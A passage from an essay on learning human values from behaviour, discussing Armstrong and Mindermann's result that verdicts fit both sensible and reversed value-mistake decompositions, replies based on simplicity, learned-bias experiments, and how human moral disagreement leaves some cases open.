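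The same problem arises with moral verdicts, because a verdict combines a rater's standard with any mistakes in applying it. The recorded verdicts fit both a rater who never errs and one who holds the opposite standard and always errs. Engineers who only want to predict verdicts can use either explanation. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares the two explanations to physical theories that make identical predictions, so no data will ever change their relative probability. The ambiguity matters if the engineers want the system to overrule a mistaken rater, because the system then has to act on the rater's standard alone.

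### Replies to Armstrong and Mindermann

Their proof ignores constant differences in length, but even a small difference can decide between pairs that fit equally well. Suppose the shortest program for the woman's behaviour encodes only her wish to visit and her poor memory. The degenerate pairs contain that program plus further instructions, and the reversed pair contains two extra minus signs. They are all slightly longer than the sensible pair, so a description-length prior would favour the sensible one.

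Armstrong and Mindermann expect the sensible pair to be considerably longer than the shortest, but they call this a conjecture and support it with informal arguments. One is that a sensible pair must specify how far each choice is a mistake. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values would have to say how much of each price was due to the digits. This shows that the sensible pair is complex, but the person's behaviour is complex too, and the argument depends on the difference in complexity between them.

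Still, it would be a coincidence if the shortest program for a brain's behaviour were divided into values and mistakes. *Learning human preferences*, a follow-up to the paper, argues that simplicity is a good guide to an agent's mechanism, but not to which part of it we should call its preferences. If someone erased the labels from a diagram of the parts, we could put "preferences" on almost any of them. The simplest labelling may reduce "beliefs" and "preferences" to channels that only pass information along, and count everything else as the part that selects actions, because this avoids having to specify where the boundaries are.

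One commenter on that essay replied with the example of a hockey match. When the teams swap ends at the start of the second period, saying that each team now has a different target is much shorter than describing every player's new movements separately. So including preferences can shorten a description. The response was that people find it easy to separate out preferences in this way because they already have a theory of mind, and that only experiments will show whether it is easy for a learner without one.

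Researchers can also add assumptions. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. The reversed pair still fits under that assumption, so they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks.

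They tested this on simulated agents that moved around a grid with rewards and hazards. Some agents gave in to nearby temptations, some misjudged risks, and some looked only a few steps ahead. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the learned planner was a neural network that only approximated planning, and the resulting inaccuracies far outweighed the benefit of the added flexibility. Better networks might remove this practical limitation.

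An observer who knows an agent's bias can even learn more about rewards from that agent than from a rational one. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent moves away from a hole whatever the rewards beyond it are, so the observer learns nothing about them from its behaviour. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can tell where that reward is.

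But the assumption has to be informative enough. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is still learning what to do and whose average regret shrinks towards zero. Without further assumptions, an observer can infer the agent's preferred action in each situation but not how it ranks the others. This is a serious gap for moral advice, because people often have to choose between two bad options.

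Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that because people often agree about one another's mistakes, they must share "normative assumptions" that go beyond simplicity. A language model might learn these assumptions from text, which is full of people explaining what they really meant. The result doesn't rule this out, but it does mean that simplicity alone won't lead the model to use those explanations to correct the raters, so someone has to build that in or train the model to do it.

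### When people disagree as well

So far we have assumed a single human rule. But people extend moral terms to new cases in different ways, and if there is no settled human extension, a network can't depart from it.

There is evidence for such variation. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People's reports of their own values can also depend on the order of the questions.

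*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) explains how this can happen without anyone making a mistake. A person may have two standards, ν₁ and ν₂, and combine them as

w ν₁ + (1 − w) ν₂,

where nothing fixes the weight w. Suppose telling a friend a painful truth scores 0.8 for honesty and 0.3 for kindness, and keeping quiet scores 0.4 and 0.6. Telling her is better if honesty has a weight of 0.5, and keeping quiet is better if it has a weight of 0.4. Someone whose weight varies between the two will answer differently on different days, and no answer is the one a network should have learned.

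Some apparent disagreements may instead come from missing information. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes two situations that have the same formal structure but prompt opposite intuitions about whose perspective should count. No rule that uses only this structure gives the intuitive answer in both. But the paper also says that the description may leave out whatever makes the difference. In that case, people may have a settled view of each situation, and the network lacks the input it would need to match them.

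The objection succeeds where people who know all the relevant facts still judge a case differently. It may well apply to someone who gives a friend a copy of memories that include a former partner's secrets. It doesn't apply to selling a copy of someone's memories without her consent, which most people would condemn as soon as they heard it described, even though nobody can do it yet. It also doesn't apply to a surgeon's operation that a network classifies as wrong because the description mentions blood.

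We can therefore treat the human extension as partial, with some acts settled as wrong, some settled as permissible and the rest open. A rule diverges if it gets a settled case wrong. Suppose 20 cases lie outside the data. If all of them are settled, only one of the 2^20 possible rules is compatible with human usage. If 12 are open, 2^12 rules are compatible, which is still only 1 in 256 because a rule must get the other eight cases right.

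A network can also go wrong on the open cases, by giving a confident verdict where informed people are divided.
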